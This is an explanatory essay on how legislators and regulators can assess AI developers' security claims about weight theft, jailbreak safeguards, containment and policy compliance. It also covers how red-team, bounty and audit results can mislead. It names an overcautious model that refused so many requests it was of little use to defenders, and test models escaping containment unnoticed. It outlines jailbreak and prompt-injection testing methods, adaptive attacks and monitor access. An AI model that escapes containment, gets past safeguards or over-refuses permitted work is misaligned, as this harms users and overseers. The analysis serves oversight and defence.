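# How legislators and regulators can judge AI developers' security claims

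## What do AI developers claim about security, and why can lawmakers not simply check?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build large AI models and sell access to them. The newest models can find and exploit software flaws and help with expert work in biology, so the companies also promise that thieves will not steal a model, that users will not get a model to help with a weapon, and that a model under test will not escape its test environment. A security claim is a developer's statement that its systems, safeguards or organisation will withstand some attack or failure. Legislators and regulators have to decide how to respond to these claims, but most of them are lay overseers, who have authority over AI developers but lack the skill to test the systems themselves.

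Lawmakers can ask AI companies about their security, but the answers are more claims that lawmakers cannot test. On April 30, 2026, Sen. Banks (2026) and Sen. Grassley wrote to AI companies and requested written answers, within four weeks, on how the companies vet staff and detect insider threats. The senators were worried about Chinese espionage, particularly the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They compared such a theft to stealing a finished product instead of a blueprint, because whoever copies the weights has the model.

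### Four kinds of claim

Every security claim rests on a threat model, which is a description of the attacker the developer means the claim to hold against, including that attacker's skills, access, money and time. A lock that stops a passer-by may not stop a locksmith, and nobody can check a claim that a system is "secure" until someone specifies the attacker. In 2026 Anthropic made four different security claims in writing, and they do not all assume the same attacker.

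One claim concerns theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a programme "to protect ASL-3 model weights against most non-state attackers". (ASL-3 is the company's label for the stronger protections it gives its more capable models.) The claim excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines broadly as any insiders who have standing access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. So the claim does not cover the attacker in the senators' letter, a Chinese state hacker. Anthropic kept the exclusion in its August report and added that no leading developer meets that bar, according to rud.is' security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). To test the theft claim, someone would have to try to break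 in through the company's network and staff as a thief would, read the access logs, and check that the listed controls work, such as the rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. A group that stages such attacks to find weaknesses before an enemy does is called a red team.

Red teams also attack the model's behaviour to test its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A jailbreak gets the model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty, a standing offer to pay people who report security flaws, had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Anthropic added that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the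 British government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. It also wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests three questions that fit this case well: what is the claim, what did the company test, and do the two match? The headline claim was that Anthropic had made the model "safe for general use". The bounty figure only partly matches that claim, because it counts universal jailbreaks and leaves out narrow ones, which each unlock one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic expects outsiders to find some narrow jailbreaks.

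Developers also make claims about containment, which means keeping a model under test inside a closed computing environment. They often switch safeguards off during tests to see what a model can do at full strength, which leaves the test environment as the only barrier. Companies rarely advertise this claim, and it tends to surface when something has gone wrong. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explained that models under test had reached real computer systems "due to a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". That explanation is itself a claim, and checking it requires network configurations and records of outgoing traffic. A period without reported incidents proves little. Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out that by Anthropic's own account the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months.

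The remaining claim is that the company follows its own published safety framework. Anthropic introduced the February report as "part of our implementation of version 3 of our Responsible Scaling Policy", which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The evidence for this claim is paperwork and interviews that show what the company wrote down in advance, what it then did, and who signed off. Anthropic also revises the framework: version 3.0 came out in February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. The newsletter writer thezvi noticed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had reworded its risk thresholds, and now takes such documents seriously but not literally. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request outside review of the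 risk reports, but thezvi noted that the trust had not used this power for the August report. The research centre GovAI welcomed the reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but observed that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

A developer can live up to one of these claims and fall short on another. For example, a company can hold a security certificate and still have a model that is easy to jailbreak. A certificate is a statement by an accredited body or accountant that an organisation or product meets a written standard. Anthropic wrote in February that it had tried to align its security programme broadly with three such standards, SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which is a weaker claim than holding certificates for them. An assessor working from ISO 27001 looks at how a company manages information, such as who may open which files and what happens after an incident. The assessor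 does not test whether someone can talk a model into designing a pathogen.

A defence against jailbreaks may also fail if the model's weights are stolen. Fable 5's main defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and block the model from answering. A thief who copied the weights would leave the classifiers behind, so a thousand hours without a universal jailbreak would be no reassurance after a theft. Keeping the weights secure doesn't ensure that only authorised people use the model. In the spring of 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems and used Mythos Preview, a restricted model unrelated to their work. Nobody took the weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a letter to the administration, Rep. Latta wrote that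 unauthorised use of Mythos through a vendor is "not model-weight theft" but is still a sign that restricted models quickly become targets.

In the larger lapse, from May 2025 to April 2026, all the traffic from contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests. The traffic involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flags. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Even skilled red-teaming of the public product would not have covered this traffic. Full compliance with the framework would also leave out hacking, which is not among the four categories of risk that Anthropic's policy covers, as rud.is noted.

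### Why an overseer cannot check directly

Few people can do this testing, and some of those best placed to do it have a commercial interest. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies' security as the field's seventh most important need. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers and governments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the firm's market. Governments have some testers of their own, but in August 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had no permanent director, as Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complained. Even a competent tester's findings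 are hard to explain to a layperson. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

Much of the evidence is also secret, often for good reason. A public list of the holes in a company's monitoring would mainly help people who want to evade that monitoring. In the August report, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its weights and blacked out caveats on six of them, so outside readers can't tell which six have caveats or what the caveats are.

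An audit is supposed to solve this problem. It is an outside examination, using non-public information, of whether a developer's claims are accurate and its practices are as stated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more cannot replace audits, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Access to such details can change a reviewer's judgement. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, received non-public material about one part of Anthropic's February report, the conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This was a criticism of the argument, not a finding that the risk was high, but a lawmaker with only the public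 version was poorly placed to make even that criticism.

Even if an overseer got a good test done, its results would soon be out of date. Fable 5 came out on June 9, and by the end of that month Anthropic had trained a new classifier for it, which blocked a reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. A red-team result from launch week therefore describes a product that has since changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want every finding to come with the conditions under which it stays valid.

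The last obstacle would remain even with unlimited experts and full access. Security is the absence of successful attacks, including future ones, and nobody can observe that. Herley (2016) argues formally in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a failure shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a system with no known flaws may still have one that nobody has found. A mathematical proof does not remove this uncertainty, because it has to assume what an attacker can and cannot do, and a real attacker may violate those assumptions. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) concludes that security claims have to improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do.

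Anthropic had this problem with its own models. After the containment failures of 2026, it admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehaviour that serious, even though the auditors had looked for it.

A developer's security claim is easier to check when it is narrower. If a developer says that certain people tried to break its safeguards for a stated time, with stated access, and failed, an outsider with the records could confirm or refute that. "Our safeguards are robust" is harder to check because it covers every future attack. But overseers want to know about future attacks, which the narrower claim does not cover.

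### Who the overseers are, and two ways to be wrong

Congressional committees can hold hearings, demand records and write laws. Individual members can send letters, but companies can choose how fully to answer them. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a bill from Rep. Ted Lieu that would mandate kill switches and require developers to report incidents and preserve the forensic records.

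In other industries, agencies can act on a product directly. The US car safety regulator can order a recall, and the medical device regulator can keep a device off the market. There is no equivalent for AI models. The White House's framework for reviewing them before release is voluntary, and when officials wanted to stop two Anthropic models in June 2026, they used export controls. State attorneys general can sue companies that mislead consumers. California's attorney general can also enforce the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it or face civil penalties. A developer's claim to follow its framework is therefore the security claim that is easiest to challenge in court, though Anthropic handles the Act's requirements in documents separate from its risk reports. Governments also buy AI,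 and a purchasing office can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen evidence, which is why Brundage and colleagues want audit requirements in public procurement.

An overseer can make two mistakes with any of these powers. One is to believe a false claim. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The contractors' classifiers were off at the time, but Anthropic had not noticed. It raised the rating retroactively when it found out. Anyone who had relied on the February rating was wrong even though nobody had lied to them, so judging whether a company is honest is not enough.

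The other mistake is to reject a sound claim. Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that if buyers at home and abroad think a "black-box" government process could suddenly block American models, they may turn to Chinese ones, which carry their own risks of censorship and espionage. The letter also describes a leading model that refused so many requests that it was of little use to defenders for digital forensics and responding to break-ins.

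Overseers are more likely to discover that they believed a false claim than that they rejected a sound one. A breach may eventually expose a false claim, but a rejected sound claim is usually forgotten, and nobody sees what the product would have done. Herley's argument explains part of this. To refute the statement "you are not secure without this measure", someone would have to find a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the advice to choose a longer one. An overseer who keeps asking for one more safeguard will hear complaints about the cost, but will never see a test result showing that the last safeguard was unnecessary.

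## What makes a claim believable to someone who cannot test it?

Used-car buyers have an easier version of the lay overseer's problem. They can't judge a car on the lot, but its owner can after driving it for years. The economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how this can stop cars from being sold at all. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and a buyer would value any given car 50% more than its owner does, so every car ought to change hands. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, and the average car is now worth about $560 to a buyer. The same thing happens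 at every price, so nobody sells anything.

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used this argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Anderson and Tyler Moore later gave a software example, reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). A user who can't tell two antivirus programs apart has no reason to pay $20 for the better one when the worse one costs $10. They point out that developers therefore earn nothing extra by strengthening their code.

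The analogy with AI is loose. Customers mostly buy a model for what it can do, and a careful developer won't leave the market because lawmakers misjudge its security. But the incentive is similar. If Congress and government purchasing offices treat a company that guards its weights well no better than one that only claims to, the first company's spending on security earns it nothing with them.

Ian Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, thinks the analogy is wrong about the sellers. A car's owner knows whether it is a lemon, but a company that sells security often doesn't know whether its product works. Grigg's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010) cites a Forrester survey, commissioned by Microsoft and RSA, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied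 widely. Anthropic's lapse with its contractors fits Grigg's account better than Akerlof's, because the company didn't know that its own filters were off. An overseer therefore has to ask whether a developer was in a position to know that its claim was true, which is separate from whether the developer is honest.

### Quality that stays hidden after the sale

A car buyer eventually learns whether the car is good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, explain that economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them, and they learn whether a wine is good by drinking it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. Medical treatment is a standard example, because a patient who recovers after an operation still doesn't know whether it was necessary. Dulleck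 and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry about having paid for nothing after the repair is done and the bill has arrived.

Security is a credence good too. A company with no known break-in may have good defences, or it may not have attracted a capable thief yet, or it may have lost something without noticing. Grigg gives the example of a burglar alarm, whose owner can check that it beeps but not that it keeps burglars out. Hiring a burglar to test it wouldn't help much, because the owner can't tell whether the burglar is competent, whether he is honest about the result, or whether the next burglar will work the same way. Grigg also quotes the computer scientist Gene Spafford, who imagined a box with a light that is supposed to come on when there is a unicorn in the room, a claim that would be hard to test.

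Liability can make up for some of what the buyer can't see. Ke, Hui and Yue, in *Information Security as a Credence Good*, model a firm that protects its clients' computer systems, where the clients can't observe how hard the firm works. Let *q* be the probability that the firm stops an attack, and suppose this protection costs the firm ½*cq*², so each extra bit of protection costs more than the last. An attack comes with probability *a* and would cost the client *v*. The contract makes the firm repay a share *β* of that loss. The firm then does best by choosing

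*q* = *aβv* / *c*

With no liability (*β* = 0), the firm's cheapest choice is no protection. If it must repay half the loss, it provides half as much protection as it would if it had to repay everything. The model leaves out reputation and conscience, so real firms should provide more protection than it predicts.

Anderson found a similar pattern in cash-machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries grew careless and had epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, but it is hard to explain why the banks that spent more had more fraud unless liability mattered.

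Ke and colleagues also considered clients who can buy a second opinion. If an independent diagnosis is cheap, the firm stops exaggerating its clients' risks, because a client who catches it will go elsewhere. Clients need to check only often enough to make cheating unprofitable. But this stops working when a breach at one client can harm the others through the firm's network. Every extra client then adds risk, so the firm would rather serve only high-risk clients at a high price, and it doesn't mind losing a low-risk client who has caught it overcharging. The second opinion changes the firm's behaviour only if the firm loses something when the opinion goes against it. An overseer who arranges an outside test of an AI model but can do nothing about a bad result should expect the same problem.

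### Signals that a weak developer can't afford

Akerlof noted that markets have ways around the lemons problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and customers can punish a brand by buying something else. In a 2004 lecture quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*, the economist David Autor went further, arguing that if sellers have a credible and affordable way to disclose quality, the lemons result reverses and good products drive down the price of bad ones. The best seller discloses first. The next best then has to disclose too, or buyers will take its product for something worse, and so on until buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality. Silence from an AI developer is harder to interpret, because the developer may have a good security reason for withholding details.

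In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence worked out when a signal can be credible. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see the applicant's education. Spence showed that education separates strong applicants from weak ones only if the weak ones need more money, time or effort to get it. Otherwise everyone gets the same amount.

In Spence's example, a weak worker is worth 1 to the employer and a strong worker is worth 2. A unit of education costs the weak worker 1 and the strong worker ½, and makes neither more productive. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, a weak worker who got the education would have 0.5 left after paying for it, and does better by skipping it and earning 1. A strong worker would have 1.25 left, so the strong worker gets the education. If the employer asked for only 0.8 units, the weak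 worker would have 1.2 left and would get the education too, so the employer would learn nothing from it.

A published safety policy does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, since either can write one about as easily. Letting a hostile expert examine the company's systems for a month and publish the results is a more believable signal, because it would mostly inconvenience a developer with good security but would also expose the weaknesses of one with bad security. However, a small company may struggle to afford the month even if its security is good, in which case the examination would separate developers by size rather than by security.

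Harder requirements aren't always more informative. In Spence's example, any threshold between 1 and 2 units of education separates the workers perfectly. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information and leaves the strong workers worse off. An overseer who wants to add a fifth audit should first ask whether any weak developer could have passed the first four.

Employers in Spence's model see how productive people are after hiring them, and correct their beliefs about what education indicates. AI overseers get little of this feedback, because security is a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase. A worthless signal can therefore survive for years. Grigg expects that in security, where neither buyers nor sellers know what works, companies will converge on a common set of "best practices" that does more to limit their exposure than to improve security.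 Anderson describes managers who buy products they know to be inferior from big-name suppliers, because that makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong.

### How far a clean report should move an overseer

Spence treats hiring as a matter of revising probabilities when new evidence comes in, and an overseer can treat a test report in the same way. The evidential strength of a report is how much likelier that report is if the claim is true than if it is false. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is

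posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's system is secure before a test report arrives. The prior odds are then 1 to 1. A secure system has a 95% chance of getting a clean report. If the test is lax, an insecure system also has a 60% chance of getting one. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, so a clean report gives posterior odds of 1.6 to 1, which is a 61% chance that the system is secure. If the test is strict and an insecure system has only a 15% chance of passing, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.15, or about 6.3, and a clean report raises the chance that the system is secure to 86%.

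The two clean reports might read identically. Any difference in how much they should persuade a reader comes entirely from how an insecure system would have done on each test, which the reports may not mention. The reader's initial confidence matters too. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the system was secure would only reach 61% after it passed the strict test.

Bad reports are much more informative than good ones. A secure system fails either test 5% of the time, while an insecure one fails the lax test 40% of the time. A bad report on the lax test therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.40, which lowers the overseer's belief that the system is secure from 50% to 11%. A bad report on the strict test lowers it to about 6%. So even a lax test is worth running, as long as the overseer doesn't treat a pass as strong evidence of security.

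These percentages apply to one claim at a time. Stanford HAI's brief distinguishes things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract ones, such as intelligence. A report can be strong evidence that the testers did not get in within a month, which is directly measurable, but weak evidence that the system is secure, which is abstract.

A lay overseer won't know whether the true figure is 60% or 15%. Red-team statistics can sometimes narrow the range. The overseer can also ask the testers how many systems have failed their test, and whether they have tried it on a system with a known flaw. If no system has ever failed, a lax test is a more likely explanation than a run of excellent clients.

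### When two experts disagree

An overseer could also collect several reports. In the example above, four clean reports from lax tests would move belief to 86%, the same as one from a strict test, but only if the tests are independent, meaning that each would have had a 40% chance of catching an insecure system that the others had missed. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, analyses this condition as part of the wider question of how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Suppose a developer's security chief testifies that no criminal group could copy the company's weights, and an outside researcher testifies that a competent one could. Goldman lists five sources of evidence for deciding whom to believe: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and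 biases, and their track records.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), Neil Levy replies that these criteria are sensible, but that laypeople can't apply them reliably when they most need to because they lack the expertise to do so.

Goldman accepts that a layperson usually can't check the technical premises of an argument, but can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is some sign of who knows more. Levy thinks this mostly rewards preparation, and that a well-prepared debater will outshine an expert who debates poorly. At a hearing Levy is probably right, since a large company can afford to coach its witness. But security experts can sometimes demonstrate a failure, even though no demonstration can prove that a system is secure. If a researcher produces a file that a company's security chief swore no outsider could reach,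 the committee can see that the chief was wrong without understanding how the researcher got it.

Agreement among experts is harder to use than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru endorses a claim, then a thousand followers who endorse it add nothing. A second expert's agreement adds something only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false, given what the first expert has already said:

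P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) > P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

Levy objects that scientists routinely and legitimately rely on each other, so a layperson can't tell healthy reliance from herding. That seems right for a whole scientific field. But an official with two security reports can simply ask whether the second firm ran its own attack or read the first firm's report. Levy's objection still applies if the firms ran separate attacks but hired people with the same training, who may all miss the same flaw.

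US courts have relied heavily on agreement among experts when judging scientific testimony. Goldman notes that from 1923 to 1993 the governing test was whether the testimony's basis had "gained general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court then recommended four criteria, which include general acceptance as well as peer review and publication. AI companies' security testing would do badly on both of these because it is often secret and only months old.

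Anyone who relies on credentials also has to judge who issued them. Levy points out that both sides in long-running disputes have excellent credentials, and that the people who spread doubt about established science found an ally in a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. In security, Anderson and Moore found evaluation schemes run so poorly that a product picked at random would be safer than one the scheme had approved. Approval from such a scheme has a likelihood ratio below 1, so an overseer who learns of it should become less confident in the product.

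Interests are easier for a layperson to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference could be due to bias, or to companies funding studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Either way, favourable conclusions are to be expected from company-sponsored studies, so an unfavourable one deserves more attention.

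Levy objects that both sides of a dispute usually have interests, and that a layperson can't judge whose are more distorting. This is a problem in security, where a developer profits if its system seems safe and a testing firm profits if it seems vulnerable. Auditors paid by the developer also have a conflict of interest. An overseer can give more weight to statements that hurt the speaker's interests. For example, Anthropic's admission that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak is better evidence than its statement that the bounty hunters had found none.

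Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of the five, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anybody there on the day will know. Levy responds with the example of a car mechanic, whose customers can tell whether a repair worked but not whether their old brake pads needed replacing. Securing a system is much like maintenance, so defenders struggle to build a record that outsiders can judge. People who find flaws have an easier time. If a researcher has reported ten flaws and the companies involved have confirmed and fixed nine, a legislator can see that the researcher is usually right.

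Levy concludes that the criteria mostly help people extend trust they already have to new sources, so applying them will further mislead those who already trust the wrong people. This conclusion is too pessimistic about officials, who have powers that ordinary laypeople lack.

Goldman points out that a juror can't look up an expert witness's record, but a committee can do that, demand documents, and ask who paid for a test. It still needs a technical adviser to judge how strict the test was. Choosing one again means deciding which expert to trust, though the committee can take its time.

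### Four questions to ask of any security claim

An overseer who can't test a claim can still ask four things about the evidence for it.

- Who produced the evidence? If the developer did, or someone the developer pays and could replace, the overseer should discount good news more heavily than bad news.
- What could they see? Someone who tested only the public version of a model has learned nothing about the contractors' version, or about how the company stores its weights.
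- Would a false claim have failed the test? This is the 60% or 15% in the worked example, and it usually matters more than anything else in the report.
- Who pays if it is wrong? People take more care over a statement when they will bear the loss, as the cash-machine banks did.

In April 2026, Senators Banks and Grassley asked AI companies for written answers about how they vet their staff. The companies have all the relevant information, but a letter doesn't test their vetting, and a false answer would look much like a true one. If a foreign intelligence service obtained a model, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

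## What does a red-team result show?

In the summer of 2026, two outside groups attacked the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got opposite results. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) ran 1,500 ready-made jailbreak attempts for the research organisation FAR.AI and found no universal jailbreak. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safeguards, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its tests, often within hours.

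Both results can be right, because the groups tested the model differently. FAR.AI wrote its attacks beforehand as chat messages and did not adapt them to the model's replies. UK AISI's testers could see how the safeguards judged each attempt, and they got the model to carry out long hacking tasks. Before releasing the model, OpenAI also worked to fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. That may explain part of the difference, although UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. A legislator who saw only FAR.AI's result would be too confident in the model.

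### How a weak system can pass

The result of a red-team exercise depends heavily on the team's skill. FAR.AI built its attacks from a collection of 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined the techniques at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the expert's (77%). Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (about 2%) and 231 of the expert's (46%) were universal. A developer that hires a mediocre team can therefore get a reassuring report even if everyone involved is honest.

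The team's job also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three jobs for outsiders in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): checking the developer's own tests, attacking the model with their own methods, and giving the developer extra staff or expertise. Outsiders doing the third job are mostly not evaluating the developer's claims, but the developer can still call them independent testers in a press release.

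The developer and the team then settle on a threat model. For hacking, OpenAI says it designs its safeguards partly to stop "moderately skilled, low-resourced individuals and small groups" from attacking poorly defended targets. A weak system can look strong if the team tests only the kind of misuse that the developer guards against best. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, a UK AISI researcher, said testers needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for help with biological weapons and ten minutes for other harmful content. A report on biology alone would be accurate but would omit how quickly testers got the other harmful content.

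A red-team result also depends on how much access the testers had. UK AISI could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that screens GPT-5.6's conversations, the exact wording of the policy it applies, and its verdicts in real time. Real attackers have none of this, so they would probably take longer than UK AISI did. Developers still have good reason to give testers this access, because inside information lets a short test stand in for a long attack. A test can understate the risk if testers have less access than an attacker would. Testers who can only use a chat window learn little about how secure the model is when customers connect it to other software and let it work unsupervised. The developer can also prepare for a scheduled test, unlike the covert tests that the US Government Accountability Office runs on federal programmes.

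A red-team result also depends on how much time and money the testers had. A team that stops after five hours will miss a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find, and will truthfully report that it found none. Large totals can hide the same problem. If 500 people each spend two hours on a bounty, the developer can advertise 1,000 hours of testing, although nobody worked long enough to find the seven-hour jailbreak. An overseer who sees a total like the 1,000 hours Anthropic reported for Fable 5 should ask how many people did the testing.

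A red-team result also depends on how success is defined. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of Anthropic's safeguards, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight harmful questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, so one that got five dangerous answers would not have counted. FAR.AI used a similar threshold, calling an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. High thresholds make sense when the aim is to find universal jailbreaks, but they can miss attacks that would help someone who needs only one answer.

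The testers then count the successful attacks, often using AI graders. Timm and colleagues compared their graders with human judgements of 600 responses. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attacks, but they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those misses are spread evenly, an attack that works on 75% of requests would score about 58%, too low for FAR.AI to call it universal. This error probably doesn't change how the models rank, as Timm and colleagues argue, but the counts are likely too low.

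The amount of red-team testing is easy to overestimate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts queries only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, because some people use bounty access for purposes other than red-teaming. It relies on the red-teamers' own reports of how long each attack took to develop.

A red-team report can make the repair of one flaw look like general security. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one succeeded on 10% of a standard set of hacking tasks when first tested against the full safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack succeeded on 0%. This is good evidence that OpenAI blocked that attack, but weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a new one.

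Finally, the weight a published report deserves depends on how it was chosen for publication. In the earlier example, a clean report from the strict test raised an overseer's confidence that the system was secure from 50% to 86%. Suppose the developer instead hires three equally strict, independent teams and publishes only the most favourable report. The chance that an insecure system gets at least one clean report rises from 15% to 39%, so the published report should raise the overseer's confidence only to about 72%. The overseer can't make that correction without knowing about the other two reports. OpenAI did publish UK AISI's unfavourable results, though in its own words.

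### The arithmetic of finding nothing

When testers find nothing, they can still calculate how weak the system might be. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of this happening is the 95% upper bound:

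(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If 300 attacks in a row fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/300, or 1% per attempt. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 failures. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three.

One per cent sounds small, but attackers can try again. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 500 attempts succeeds with probability

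1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

A system can survive 300 attempts and still be weak enough that nearly every attacker with 500 attempts would get through. The true success rate per attempt may be far below 1%, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 500 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 29,000 attempts without a success.

FAR.AI tried 1,000 random attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and none succeeded, but many working attacks could remain. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate at 0.3%. The program drew the attacks from more than 100 million possible combinations of techniques, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The result is therefore compatible with hundreds of thousands of working universal jailbreaks among those combinations, or with none. Timm and colleagues handle this uncertainty well. For models that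 withstood every attack, they report a minimum estimate of the cost of finding a jailbreak and add that the true cost could be far higher.

The calculation is too optimistic if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and rewording makes no difference. The testers have then in effect made ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 26% per idea. Few summaries would let a reader tell whether the testers tried 300 ideas or ten.

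### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three also assumes that an attacker uses the same methods as the testers, and that the 500th attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Real attackers learn from each refusal and change their methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much this matters. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as an email. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

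Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences again, using programs that revised their attempts after each failure and a contest with over 500 participants. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that had let through only about 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through over 95% of the adaptive ones. For another, the share rose from 2% to 96%. One filter did better, but attackers still got past it 71% of the time.

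In a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time. Attackers beat one defence 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time when they knew all about it, which is a good reason for testers to report what they knew.

Many of the designers had tested their defences on collections of old attacks, some of which they had also used to build the defences. This could make the defences look stronger than they were, even if the designers had not been careless or dishonest. Nasr and colleagues conclude, much as Herley did, that the most testers can do to support a security claim is to try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

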